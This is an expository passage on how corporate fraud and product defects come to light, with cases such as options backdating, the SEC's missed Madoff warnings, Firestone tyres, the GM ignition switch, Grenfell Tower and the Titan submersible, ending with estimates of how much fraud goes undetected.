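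Lie needed only the reported dates of option grants and the share prices around them, all of which were public. In a 2005 paper in *Management Science*, he studied nearly 6,000 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. When a grant did not follow a fixed annual schedule, the shares tended to fall just before the reported date and rise just after it. Executives who know that good news is coming may ask for their options first, but they can't foresee the stock market as a whole, and the part of the rise that came from the market showed the same pattern. Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates afterwards.

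From August 2002, the law required executives to report a grant within two business days, which left little time to choose its date in hindsight. In a later paper, Randall Heron and Lie used this change as a test and found that the pattern disappeared for grants reported within a day. It persisted for grants reported late, and tended to be stronger the longer the delay.

The *Wall Street Journal* applied the same reasoning to individual companies, where the odds against chance can be very long. A month has about 21 trading days. If Calder had granted options once a year for six years on days chosen at random, the chance that every grant fell on the lowest price of its month would be 1 in 21⁶, or about 1 in 86 million. We would not expect to see this even once among 4,000 honest companies.

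This screen could single out companies when the accounting scores could not, because honest companies often have growing receivables but have no ordinary reason to grant options at the month's lowest price year after year. Harry Markopolos used similar reasoning when he warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were too steady to be real.

After the *Journal*'s article in March 2006, the SEC and the Justice Department investigated more than 100 companies. Many restated their accounts, and dozens of executives and directors left. William McGuire, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, lost his job and agreed in 2007 to a settlement worth $468 million. Investigators still needed emails and board minutes to prove who had picked the dates, and by then they had the power to demand those records.

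## Regulators and inspectors: legal powers and missed warnings

The investigators in the backdating cases could demand emails and board minutes, but reporters, short sellers and professors have no such power. If the SEC suspects Calder, the invented pump maker, it can order the company to hand over its ledger and Calder's bank to hand over the statements, and it can question the finance manager under oath. An inspector from the medical-device regulator can enter the factory, and the agency can stop Calder from selling pumps until the company fixes the problems the inspector found.

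Regulators still have to decide which companies to look at. SEC staff can examine brokers and investment advisers without suspecting wrongdoing, but they don't routinely visit ordinary listed companies. Instead, they review each company's published accounts at least once every three years, as the law requires, but a dishonest manager will already have falsified those. The SEC also oversees more than 30,000 brokers, funds and other financial firms, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). Its staff can examine few of them closely in any year, and may not understand the businesses they choose.

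### Finding fraud during other inspections

Dyck and colleagues found that industry regulators, such as those for drugs, energy and health care, exposed twice as many fraud cases as the SEC. They attribute the difference to industry regulators coming across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while a securities regulator has to search for it among thousands of companies.

Schein Pharmaceutical, an American generic drug maker in the sample, stopped production at its Phoenix factory in 1998 after the FDA acted over manufacturing standards. Schein had gone public that year, and investors sued, claiming that managers had hidden the factory's problems. The FDA's staff had a reason to be in the factory and knew what a safe one looked like, though they had no interest in Schein's share price.

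This works only when the lie is about something the inspector came to check. Calder's inspector might notice a contaminated production line that managers had hidden from shareholders, but not the 60 invented clinics.

### Why Madoff's returns were impossible

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known Wall Street brokerage and, more discreetly, managed money for clients. Many of them invested through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it on to him. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones.

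Harry Markopolos managed options at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. In late 1999 a colleague told him about Madoff's returns, and the firm asked him to copy Madoff's strategy to compete for the same clients. Markopolos told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009) that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page description.

Madoff claimed to buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of 100 big American companies. He said he also bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which raised cash but gave up any gain above a higher level. Between those two levels, his clients' money should have risen and fallen with the market. Suppose the index stood at 100, the puts took effect at 97 and the calls at 103. If the market then fell 10 percent, the clients would lose about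 3 percent, before dividends and the price of the options, rather than make a profit.

The version of Markopolos's complaint among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) compares this strategy with the returns Madoff reported from January 1993 to March 2000. The S&P 500 stock index fell in 26 of those 87 months, and Madoff reported losses in three. In August 1998 the index fell 14.58 percent and he reported a gain of 0.30 percent. The correlation between his returns and the index was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move in step. Markopolos would have accepted a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. Dividends could not make up the difference, because the shares paid less than 1 percent a year.

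Index options give little protection against the failure of a single company, so a portfolio of 33 equal holdings would also lose 3 percent if one company collapsed. But Madoff's worst month in more than seven years was a loss of 1.44 percent.

Markopolos's other calculation concerned the number of options. Madoff's marketing material said that the puts and the calls each covered the full value of the shares. On 2 May 2000 there were 102,745 call contracts on the index outstanding at the Chicago exchange where they traded. Each covered $100 times the index, which stood at 776.75:

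102,745 × $100 × 776.75 ≈ $8 billion

The puts came to about $9.5 billion. In one submission, Markopolos's estimates of the money in Madoff's strategy ranged from $3 billion to $10 billion. The lowest would have required more than a third of all the calls in existence, and the highest more than all of them.

Madoff might have bought options privately from banks instead. Employees of another investment firm considered this in emails that the SEC later found, and concluded that nobody would have taken the other side of so many trades. Markopolos thought at first that the returns might be real but earned illegally through front-running. Madoff's brokerage handled customers' orders, so he could have bought shares just before a large order pushed up the price. Markopolos largely dropped this idea in 2002, after European banks and funds told him that Madoff still accepted their money. Front-running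 yields a limited profit, which new investors would dilute, whereas a Ponzi scheme always needs new investors.

Harry Markopolos had no inside documents, and told the SEC that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions". But his arithmetic showed that Madoff could not be doing what he claimed, and the SEC had the power to find out what Madoff was actually doing.

### What the SEC's examiners checked

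H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated the agency after Madoff's fraud collapsed. He told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One came from Markopolos, who submitted versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. Others came from a hedge fund manager and an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million. Two financial publications also questioned Madoff's steady returns in 2001. The complaints led to three examinations and two investigations, and the 1992 examination and investigation ran at the same time.

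| Year | Reason for the inquiry | What SEC staff did | What they failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A Madoff associate offered customers "100%" safe investments | Made sure the associate's customers got their money back | Ask the clearing house for Madoff's records, instead of taking copies from him |
| 2004 | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Looked for front-running and drafted a request for independent trading data | Send the request |
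| 2005 | The other firm's emails | Looked for front-running and asked Barclays about trades | Follow up when Barclays reported no recent activity |
| 2006 | Markopolos's third version | Took Madoff's testimony and considered whether he should register as an adviser | Check his trades with the clearing house |

The clearing house was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records the shares that US brokers hold. Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number in 2006. According to the ABA Journal, he later said, "I thought it was the end, game over." He expected them to call DTC on Monday morning, but they never did.

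For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants later compared Madoff's paperwork for one feeder fund with his firm's holdings at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). They looked at shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. The paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares for that one fund, but the whole firm held 90,200 at DTC.

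Madoff had not registered his fund business, but SEC examiners could still inspect all of the brokerage's books (Hamilton, 2009). Kotz did not find that anybody had bribed or pressured them. They knew more about brokers than about money managers and had no significant experience of verifying investment returns. They looked for front-running because it was a familiar offence at a brokerage. The 2004 team worked from Washington and the 2005 team from New York, and Madoff himself told one team about the other. The Washington staff didn't send their request for trading data because they thought the data would take too long to review.

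The staff also doubted their informant. In November 2005, Lamore (2005) told colleagues in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting* that Markopolos wanted to make money and was on "a fishing expedition". Markopolos had asked about a reward. But in the covering email that Lamore was forwarding, Markopolos pointed out that the SEC's reward program applied only to insider trading, so he could expect little if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

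The warnings look clearer in hindsight, and many complaints to the SEC are worthless. Kotz's best evidence that this doesn't excuse the SEC is that private firms saw the same warning signs and refused to invest, even though they had no power to demand records. The firms needed only a doubt to refuse, while the SEC needed proof, but it could have got most of that proof with one request to DTC.

The examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some took that as a reason to trust him with their money.

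### How the fraud ended

During the 2008 financial crisis, investors needed cash. Many hedge funds held assets that were hard to sell, but Madoff claimed to own shares in the largest American companies, which are easy to sell, so the feeder funds asked him for their money first. He could not pay. He confessed to his sons in December, they reported him, and the SEC charged him on the 11th. He pleaded guilty in March 2009 and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

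The SEC's examination office accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations, including that it review tips within 30 days and, whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud, check a sample of trades with outsiders.

### Distance, workload and secret investigations

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, as one would expect if it were short of staff and travel money. Those companies were also less likely to restate their accounts. Managers who see the SEC at work nearby may be more careful, but companies in cities with SEC offices also differ in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure. Being nearby does not ensure that the SEC finds a fraud. The office that examined Madoff in 2005 was in the same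 city as his firm and did not uncover his.

Heavy workloads also seem to hamper investigations. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024) found in *Wearing Out the Watchdog* that SEC offices with larger case backlogs were less likely to open new investigations and took longer to finish them.

The SEC also investigates more companies than its published cases suggest. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2021) uses records of the investigations that the agency closed between 2000 and 2017. Companies initially disclosed only 19 percent of them. The investigated companies later performed worse, so SEC staff were probably not choosing targets at random. At the companies with the worst outcomes, executives sold unusually large amounts of their own shares while the investigation was still secret. An undisclosed investigation may eventually stop a fraud, but it does not warn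 people who buy the shares in the meantime.

### Screening earnings per share

The SEC has also begun to find cases by analysing data, without waiting for a tip. In September 2020 it announced the first two cases from a programme that looks for suspicious patterns in earnings per share, the profit divided by the number of shares. One was against Interface, a flooring company, which had made unsupported adjustments that helped it meet analysts' forecasts. Interface paid a $5 million penalty.

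The SEC has not published its method, but academic work suggests how such a screen could work. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent. If a company with 100 million shares earns $22.4 million, it earns 22.4 cents a share and reports 22. With another $100,000 of profit, it would earn 22.5 cents a share and could report 23. Malenko and Grundfest, in *Quadrophobia*, found that the digit 4 appears in the tenths-of-a-cent place less often than expected, and that companies that persistently avoid it are more likely to restate their accounts or face SEC charges.

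The absence of 4s in one company's record is weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest company should have a 4 in that place about one quarter in ten and so has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of having none in five years. Among 4,000 honest companies, nearly 500 would have no 4s by chance. A regulator can still use the signal by privately asking for the records of late adjustments and dropping the matter if the adjustments have a proper explanation. The method suits small manipulations like Interface's and would probably miss the 60 clinics at Calder, where managers invented far more profit than they needed to round up.

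### Fewer cases in 2025 and 2026

SEC enforcement has fallen since 2023, most steeply against listed companies, where it matters most for accounting fraud. The SEC filed 431 standalone cases, which exclude follow-up proceedings and actions over late filings, in the year to September 2024. It filed 303 the next year and 235 in fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Less than 7 percent of the 2026 cases, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries. About 45 of the 235 came from sweeps against firms that had allegedly filed false registration forms, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

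Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told Congress in 2025 that the agency's staff had fallen from about 5,000 to about 4,200. He wants the agency to focus on straightforward fraud. Its new enforcement director told Reuters he was comfortable with his staffing, but Democrats in Congress say the SEC is retreating.

Case numbers can't show whether the SEC's smaller staff are missing frauds, because they depend on what the commissioners choose to pursue as well as on what the staff find. In the year to September 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action, a type of figure it had never disclosed before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Presumably some of the companies involved were honest and others were hard to prove a case against. Cases usually concern conduct from years earlier, so any frauds the staff are missing now would not show up in the figures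 until later, if at all.

### Acting on other people's tips

Dyck and colleagues credit whoever first exposed each fraud. Regulators' defenders can fairly object to this measure, because much of a regulator's work begins with somebody else's suspicion. The FDA did not discover Ranbaxy's false data, but without its inspections and the federal search, Dinesh Thakur's claims would have been only a former employee's accusations. At Theranos, inspectors acting on Erika Cheung's letter obtained the records that settled the dispute. Regulators would rank much higher in a count of who proved or stopped each fraud.

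Regulators' mistakes also do more damage because nobody else can demand the same records. Germany's regulator, BaFin, pursued Wirecard's critics while the company went on borrowing. The SEC Office of Inspector General noted that Madoff's feeder funds and their auditors had no access to the trading data that would have exposed him. Markopolos took his evidence to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in December 2005, but the newspaper did not publish it. A reporter could not have looked up Madoff's account at the clearing house.

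## Accidents and their investigations as the first sign of a design flaw

Madoff's real shareholdings were on record at the clearing house, so anyone with the power to ask could have exposed him years earlier, but an engineering flaw may leave no such record. The battery fault in the infusion pump made by the invented company Calder may stay hidden until it harms patients, and probably for some time after that.

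If a rare software fault makes a drug pump give double doses, the first patients affected will be in different hospitals, perhaps years apart. Each ward will see one case and will probably assume that the nurse typed in the wrong rate. A hospital that has used the pump thousands of times without trouble will find that easier to believe than a software fault, and may retrain the nurse and put the pump back into use. Similarly, drivers speed, drink and look at their phones, so a police officer who finds a car against a tree has little reason to suspect the ignition switch.

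### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Statisticians who want to know how high the failure rate could still be after a clean test usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

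e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *p* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a product has no failures in *n* uses, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is a 95 percent bound, because a product with a higher failure rate would get through *n* uses without a failure less than one time in 20.

If a car has a defect that kills somebody once in 10 million trips, and the manufacturer makes a million test trips, it should expect 0.1 deaths. The chance that nobody dies is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, so the car will very probably pass. The clean result shows only that the car kills no more than about three people per million trips, 30 times the true rate. The company would need 30 million trips without a death to bring that bound down to the true rate.

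Suppose the company sells 100,000 of these cars and each makes 1,000 trips a year. That is 100 million trips, so about ten people a year will die. Customers make as many trips in four days as the testers made in the whole programme.

The rule also assumes that test conditions match real ones, which is difficult to arrange for a pump and harder for an AI agent that people can give almost any task. If Calder's testers never change the battery during an infusion, they will learn nothing about the double dose from 30 million clean infusions.

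Engineers can measure parts directly, which is a better method than counting deaths. A torque gauge will reveal a switch that turns too easily the first time somebody uses the gauge. The arithmetic therefore explains why a flaw can go unnoticed in road tests, but it doesn't excuse a company that measured the part and ignored the result.

### Firestone tyres and an insurer's claims

Someone who sees accidents from all over the country is more likely to notice a rare flaw than someone who sees only one. Samuel Boyden worked at State Farm, the largest car insurer in the United States, where claims staff phoned head office about anything unusual. In June 1998 he received one call about a Firestone ATX tyre whose tread had peeled off, and in July three. He looked through older records and found 21 cases in all. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers from 1991 to 1995, and two were fatal.

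Boyden explained at hearings published by the House Commerce Committee (2001) that he emailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, on 22 July 1998. He got no reply on the subject. He raised it again by phone in 1999, and by that December he had about 35 more cases to report, but the agency still did not investigate.

Boyden cautioned that a trend in claims isn't proof of a defect. He also didn't have all of State Farm's cases, since claims staff phoned in only when they chose to. But Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called 21 cases "almost astronomical". He told the committee that few people complain about tyres. In the 1970s his group had received no more than 100 tyre complaints a year, compared with 15,000 about vehicles. He also said that NHTSA often opened an investigation after only two complaints.

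Firestone had much better data. The committee's investigators found that its factory in Decatur, Illinois, produced 17 to 18 percent of the tyres in question but 57 percent of the tread separations in 1999. If Decatur's share of production was 17.5 percent, a tyre from there was about six times as likely to fail as one from another plant:

(57 ÷ 17.5) ÷ (43 ÷ 82.5) ≈ 6

This figure is rough because some of the tyres that failed in 1999 were made in earlier years. Anyone at Firestone with the claims and production records could have calculated it, but the company gave NHTSA none of the claims data, and NHTSA apparently didn't ask for it. By then, Ford was replacing the tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia. According to a 1999 memo about those replacements, Firestone's lawyers worried that the US Department of Transportation would have to be notified, since Firestone sold the same tyre in the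 United States.

In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report on the tyres. Viewers phoned NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May, and in August Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres. By the September hearing, investigators had linked nearly 90 deaths to the tyres. Under Dyck and colleagues' rules, a journalist would probably get the credit, although Boyden had written to NHTSA 19 months before the broadcast.

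Lawyers for injured drivers also had evidence. Ditlow said Ford and Firestone had been settling lawsuits on condition that the other side kept quiet. The *New York Times* reported that lawyers had known of the defects since 1996 and had not filed complaints with NHTSA, which left the agency's database almost empty. Strategic Safety, a consulting firm that had worked to expose the tyres, replied that the database held 36 complaints by June 1999, according to Just Auto's *The New York Times article "SUV Tyre Defects were Known in '96*. Either way, a lawyer's duty is to win for the client, and warning other drivers may not help with that.

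A pattern in claims shows that something is wrong but not what. Barry's Tire Tech's *The Ford / Firestone Controversy* quotes an expert commissioned by Firestone, who wrote that because only a fraction of a percent of the tyres failed, nobody could realistically expect to find a single cause.

### The parts of an investigation

Suppose a patient at one hospital dies of an overdose and the staff lock Calder's pump away without resetting it. This preserves the evidence, including the memory that recorded each button press. Engineers then reconstruct the accident by repeating the logged steps on that pump and others until one delivers a double dose. Anyone with a pump can now confirm the battery fault for themselves. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes similarly relied on flight recorders to reconstruct what happened.

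Investigators also need to find out who knew about the flaw. They order Calder to hand over its emails and design records, and question its engineers under oath. If an engineer emailed a colleague about the battery in March and the patient died in June, someone knew about the flaw before the death, and the investigators can ask everyone who received the email what they did next. If years of records don't mention the flaw, probably nobody knew about it. The dated documents matter more than the testimony, since witnesses forget and sometimes lie. A public report lets other hospitals stop using the pump and lets outsiders check the investigators' reasoning.

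In the United States, a bereaved family can sue, and its lawyer can then demand documents and question employees without having to persuade a regulator that the case deserves attention. But the family may accept a settlement that keeps the evidence secret, and a lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings will turn down small cases. A public inquiry isn't limited in these ways, but it usually begins only after a disaster that makes the news.

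### The General Motors ignition switch

Before General Motors (GM) began making a new ignition switch in 2002, its engineers tested a prototype that turned too easily to meet the company's specification. The engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, approved it anyway. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine would then stall, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

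GM knew about the stalling early. In a February 2005 notice to dealers, it blamed the weak switch and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). GM did not send the notice to owners.

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when the engine of her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt cut out and she crashed. Her parents sued. A mechanic working with their lawyer, Lance Cooper, first suspected the power steering because GM had already recalled Cobalts over it. Data from the car's airbag module ruled that out, and in October 2012 Cooper contacted Mark Hood, an engineer in Florida who investigates failed parts.

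Hood photographed, X-rayed and dismantled a 2005 switch without finding out why the engine had shut off. Then he bought a replacement for $30 from a GM dealer, according to a press report quoted in Deadline Detroit's *How a Florida Engineer Found a Fatal Flaw in Chevy Cobalt*, which took more force to turn. He collected other switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured the force each one needed, and took them apart. In NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), he said the plunger, the small part that holds the key in position, was different in the stiffer switches. Somebody at GM had changed the part, though the company's engineers initially denied it when Cooper questioned them under oath.

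GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that GM's investigators did not learn that the switch had changed until the Meltons' expert compared the parts in 2013. The table combines his account with *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

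| When | Who had evidence | What they had | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | GM engineers | Cobalts that stalled when the key slipped | They thought stalling was not a safety problem, didn't realise it disabled the airbags, and rejected a change to the key that cost less than a dollar |
| 2006 | DeGiorgio | Knowledge that he had approved a stiffer switch | He kept the old part number and later denied the change |
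| 2007 | NHTSA | A state trooper's report linking the airbags to the switch, and three crash investigations that the agency had commissioned | Staff did not follow up and did not understand the airbag systems |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers | A pattern of airbag failures that could cost GM punitive damages | They warned GM, but its staff showed no urgency |
| Spring 2012 | GM investigators, some supervisors and company lawyers | Knowledge that the switch could disable the airbags | Staff kept the matter out of the normal recall process |

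The unchanged part number misled GM's investigators more than DeGiorgio's denial alone could have. One investigator noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The company's records suggested it hadn't. GM's staff wrote in slides, later published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that every model year used the same switch part number. A few other engineers had received emails about the new part but apparently didn't understand their significance, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. The investigators could have settled the question as Hood did, by taking two switches apart.

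Several months before Cooper contacted Hood, people at GM already knew that the switch could disable the airbags. Hood removed GM's main reason for doubting that the switch explained the crashes. GM still took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. It recalled about 700,000 vehicles in February 2014 and had extended the recall to more than 2 million by March.

Valukas concluded that GM's staff had been incompetent and neglectful but found no cover-up. His evidence was extensive, but GM had hired him, and he had no access to employees of Delphi, which supplied the switch, as Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2014) reported. The Meltons' lawyers said the documents they had obtained showed that GM had hidden the problem. In November 2014, emails came to light about GM's efforts to get a better switch into production. GM had not told the regulator about these efforts at the time, and Valukas's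 report did not mention them. Valukas said the emails didn't change his conclusions, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

In September 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers about it. It forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the agreement. The admission covers only the period from spring 2012, so it is compatible with Valukas's account of the earlier years. It was common knowledge among GM's engineers that the switch was loose, but the danger this posed to the airbags seems to have begun as an unknown flaw and become a concealed failure once staff understood it.

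Nobody had a reliable count of the deaths even by September 2015. GM had linked 13 deaths to its ignition switch in mid-2014 and acknowledged 15 by September 2015, when Reuters put the number at 124, according to Just Auto's *GM pays $900m to defer ignition switch prosecution*. The counts differ partly because they required different standards of proof. Years after a crash, it can be hard to tell whether the switch, the driver or the road caused a death.

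### Where recalls come from

After Firestone, Congress passed the TREAD Act of 2000, which made manufacturers send NHTSA data on claims so that its staff could look for patterns like the one Boyden found. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* describes a later recall of 250,000 Bridgestone tyres that this data allegedly prompted. The data made no difference in GM's case. By the end of 2013 the company had reported 2,004 claims of death or injury in the cars it later recalled, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. NHTSA's staff therefore had plenty of data to examine, although most of these claims may have had nothing to do with the switch, since such claims come from crashes of every kind.

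American manufacturers formally start almost all recalls themselves. NHTSA's statistics separate the recalls that its investigations influenced from those that companies began without an investigation, but they don't show who first noticed the defect. A company may act only after customers have complained or a family has sued. The Cobalt recall would count as GM's own, because NHTSA had never opened a formal defect investigation into the switch.

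Ditlow told Congress in 2000 that in 30 years his organisation had never found a defect before the manufacturer had. He campaigned against the car industry and was suing Ford and Firestone at the time, but his claim holds for both Firestone and GM. If he was right, customers, insurers and regulators mostly force companies to admit flaws that somebody on the staff has already noticed.

### Grenfell Tower

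On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread over the outside of the whole building and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's first report, in October 2019, covered the night of the fire and how the flames had spread. Its second, published on 4 September 2024, explained how the building had come to have such dangerous walls, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024).

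The inquiry concluded that the largest contributor to the fire was the cladding, thin metal panels made by Arconic with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic had commissioned fire tests years before the refurbishment, and they showed that the panels performed poorly, and worst when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell. Arconic did not give these results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products, according to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. The BBA then issued a certificate containing statements that Arconic knew were false.

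Celotex and Kingspan made the insulation behind Grenfell's panels. Celotex wanted to sell its product for tall buildings, which required a large-scale fire test. In 2014 it passed one after fitting fire-resistant boards into the test wall, then left the boards out of its published description. This closely resembles the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Kingspan, which supplied about 5 percent of Grenfell's insulation, had also misled the market about where builders could safely use its product. According to Sood and Lewis (2024), the inquiry found deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate tests and misrepresent the data.

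The tests had already shown the danger, so the 3/*n* rule is not relevant to this case. The fire gave investigators the power to demand the test records. The manufacturers had the strongest evidence and a commercial reason to hide it. The BBA and the Building Research Establishment, the private test house that ran Celotex's test, were supposed to check the manufacturers' claims, but they earned fees from the companies whose products they assessed. The inquiry criticised both for putting commercial interests ahead of independence and rigour, the International Bar Association reported.

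The government had evidence too. Cuffe reports in *Failed by 'incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed'* that the inquiry said the government had been "well aware" of the risks and had failed to act. Some manufacturers cite this in their defence, arguing that everybody knew the material burned. That argument can't account for the test results they withheld, because a buyer who knows that plastic burns still doesn't know how a particular panel behaves on a wall.

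The full account took seven years. Engineers worked out how the fire had spread in about two years, and the inquiry spent most of the remaining time establishing who had known what, which it set out in a 1,571-page report. Other buildings had the same kind of cladding during those seven years, so the inquiry's early findings mattered more for safety than its later ones.

### The Titan submersible

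OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. Its hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths, and no independent body had certified it. In June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive and killed all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

David Lochridge, who had run OceanGate's marine operations, had warned Rush that the vessel was unsafe. OceanGate dismissed him in 2018. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, and the company sued him. US Coast Guard investigators found that OSHA had not properly followed up his complaint. According to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*, the investigators wrote that if OSHA had done so, OceanGate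 might have complied with the rules or given up its *Titanic* dives.

Lochridge had access, expertise and the willingness to speak, but he took his evidence to an agency that mainly deals with how employers treat workers. The Coast Guard knew far more about vessels, and its report recommended that the two agencies communicate better. The Coast Guard had an interest in pointing out another agency's mistake, but it also recommended tighter federal rules for submersibles, which would add to its own duties.

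The successful dives after 2018 probably made the warnings look exaggerated. But if a submersible has returned safely from 20 dives to the same depth, the exact version of the 3/*n* calculation still allows a risk of failure as high as about 14 percent per dive. Even that bound would be too low for *Titan*, because the calculation assumes a constant risk and each dive may have weakened the hull. The investigators concluded that the hull had probably also deteriorated in storage between seasons, and that OceanGate had not investigated signs of structural trouble on earlier dives, PortNews reported.

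The Coast Guard published its 335-page report in August 2025, after salvage crews had recovered wreckage from the seabed and former employees had testified in public for two weeks. The former employees described a company that silenced critics (Michigan Public, 2025), and the investigators wrote that managers had intimidated staff who raised concerns. The investigators also blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. Lochridge had told the government he feared the vessel was unsafe five years before the accident, when an inspector could still have examined the hull in a workshop.

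## How much fraud is never detected

The Grenfell fire and the loss of the *Titan* forced governments to investigate, but an accounting fraud can end without any such event. Suppose Calder, the invented pump maker, wins enough real customers over two years to meet its sales targets. Its managers then write off the 60 made-up clinics, a few at a time, as customers who never paid. The billing clerk changes jobs, the share price never collapses and nobody sues. The case will not appear in any study of who exposes fraud, because those studies start from frauds that somebody found.

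Governments can ask households whether they have been burgled, but Calder's shareholders could not report a fraud they didn't know about. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government does not measure rates of corporate crime at all. Researchers have to estimate the number of hidden frauds from the ones that surfaced.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

The detection likelihood is the probability that a fraud which managers have committed is ever found. Anyone who knew it could work out the total by division:

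frauds committed = frauds caught ÷ detection likelihood

If 30 of 1,000 large companies are found to have committed fraud in some year, and one fraud in three comes to light, then 90 of the 1,000 committed fraud. The share that comes to light is hard to measure because it depends on how many frauds nobody has found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

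Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After Enron failed, these clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose Andersen's mistakes before becoming responsible for them. Reporters and short sellers were also looking for the next Enron, and the clients' own directors wanted to clear their companies of suspicion. The researchers date this scrutiny from the end of November 2001. They counted only frauds that had begun by then and came to light before the end of 2003, so fear of the scrutiny can't have changed how many were committed.

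Suppose there are 300 Andersen clients and 2,400 other companies, and that 10 percent of each group are committing fraud, which makes 30 frauds and 240. The scrutiny exposes all 30 at Andersen's clients, or 10 for every 100 companies. Ordinary vigilance exposes 80 of the 240 elsewhere, or 3.3 for every 100 companies. An outsider can see only those two rates, but their ratio is

3.3 ÷ 10 = 0.33

This is the share of the other companies' frauds that were detected, 80 out of 240. The outsider doesn't need to know that 10 percent of companies were cheating, because that rate is the same in both groups and cancels out.

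If the scrutiny had missed six of the 30 frauds, Andersen's clients would have shown 8 frauds for every 100 companies. The ratio would have been 3.33 ÷ 8, or 0.42, and the outsider would have overestimated detection. For this reason the researchers describe their ratio as an upper bound on the likelihood of detection, and their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound. But if Andersen's clients had been twice as fraudulent as other companies, with 60 frauds among the 300, the ratio would have been 0.17, half the true figure. The upper bound therefore holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies.

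### One in three

The real comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues repeated it for four kinds of misconduct. The counts in this table follow from the total number of cases and the ratio they report for each kind.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
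| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, except for clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their preferred estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts. The other two measures include misconduct that an auditor would probably miss, such as the auction house Sotheby's failure to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price-fixing. Some of those cases presumably stayed hidden even at Andersen's former clients, which would raise the ratio.

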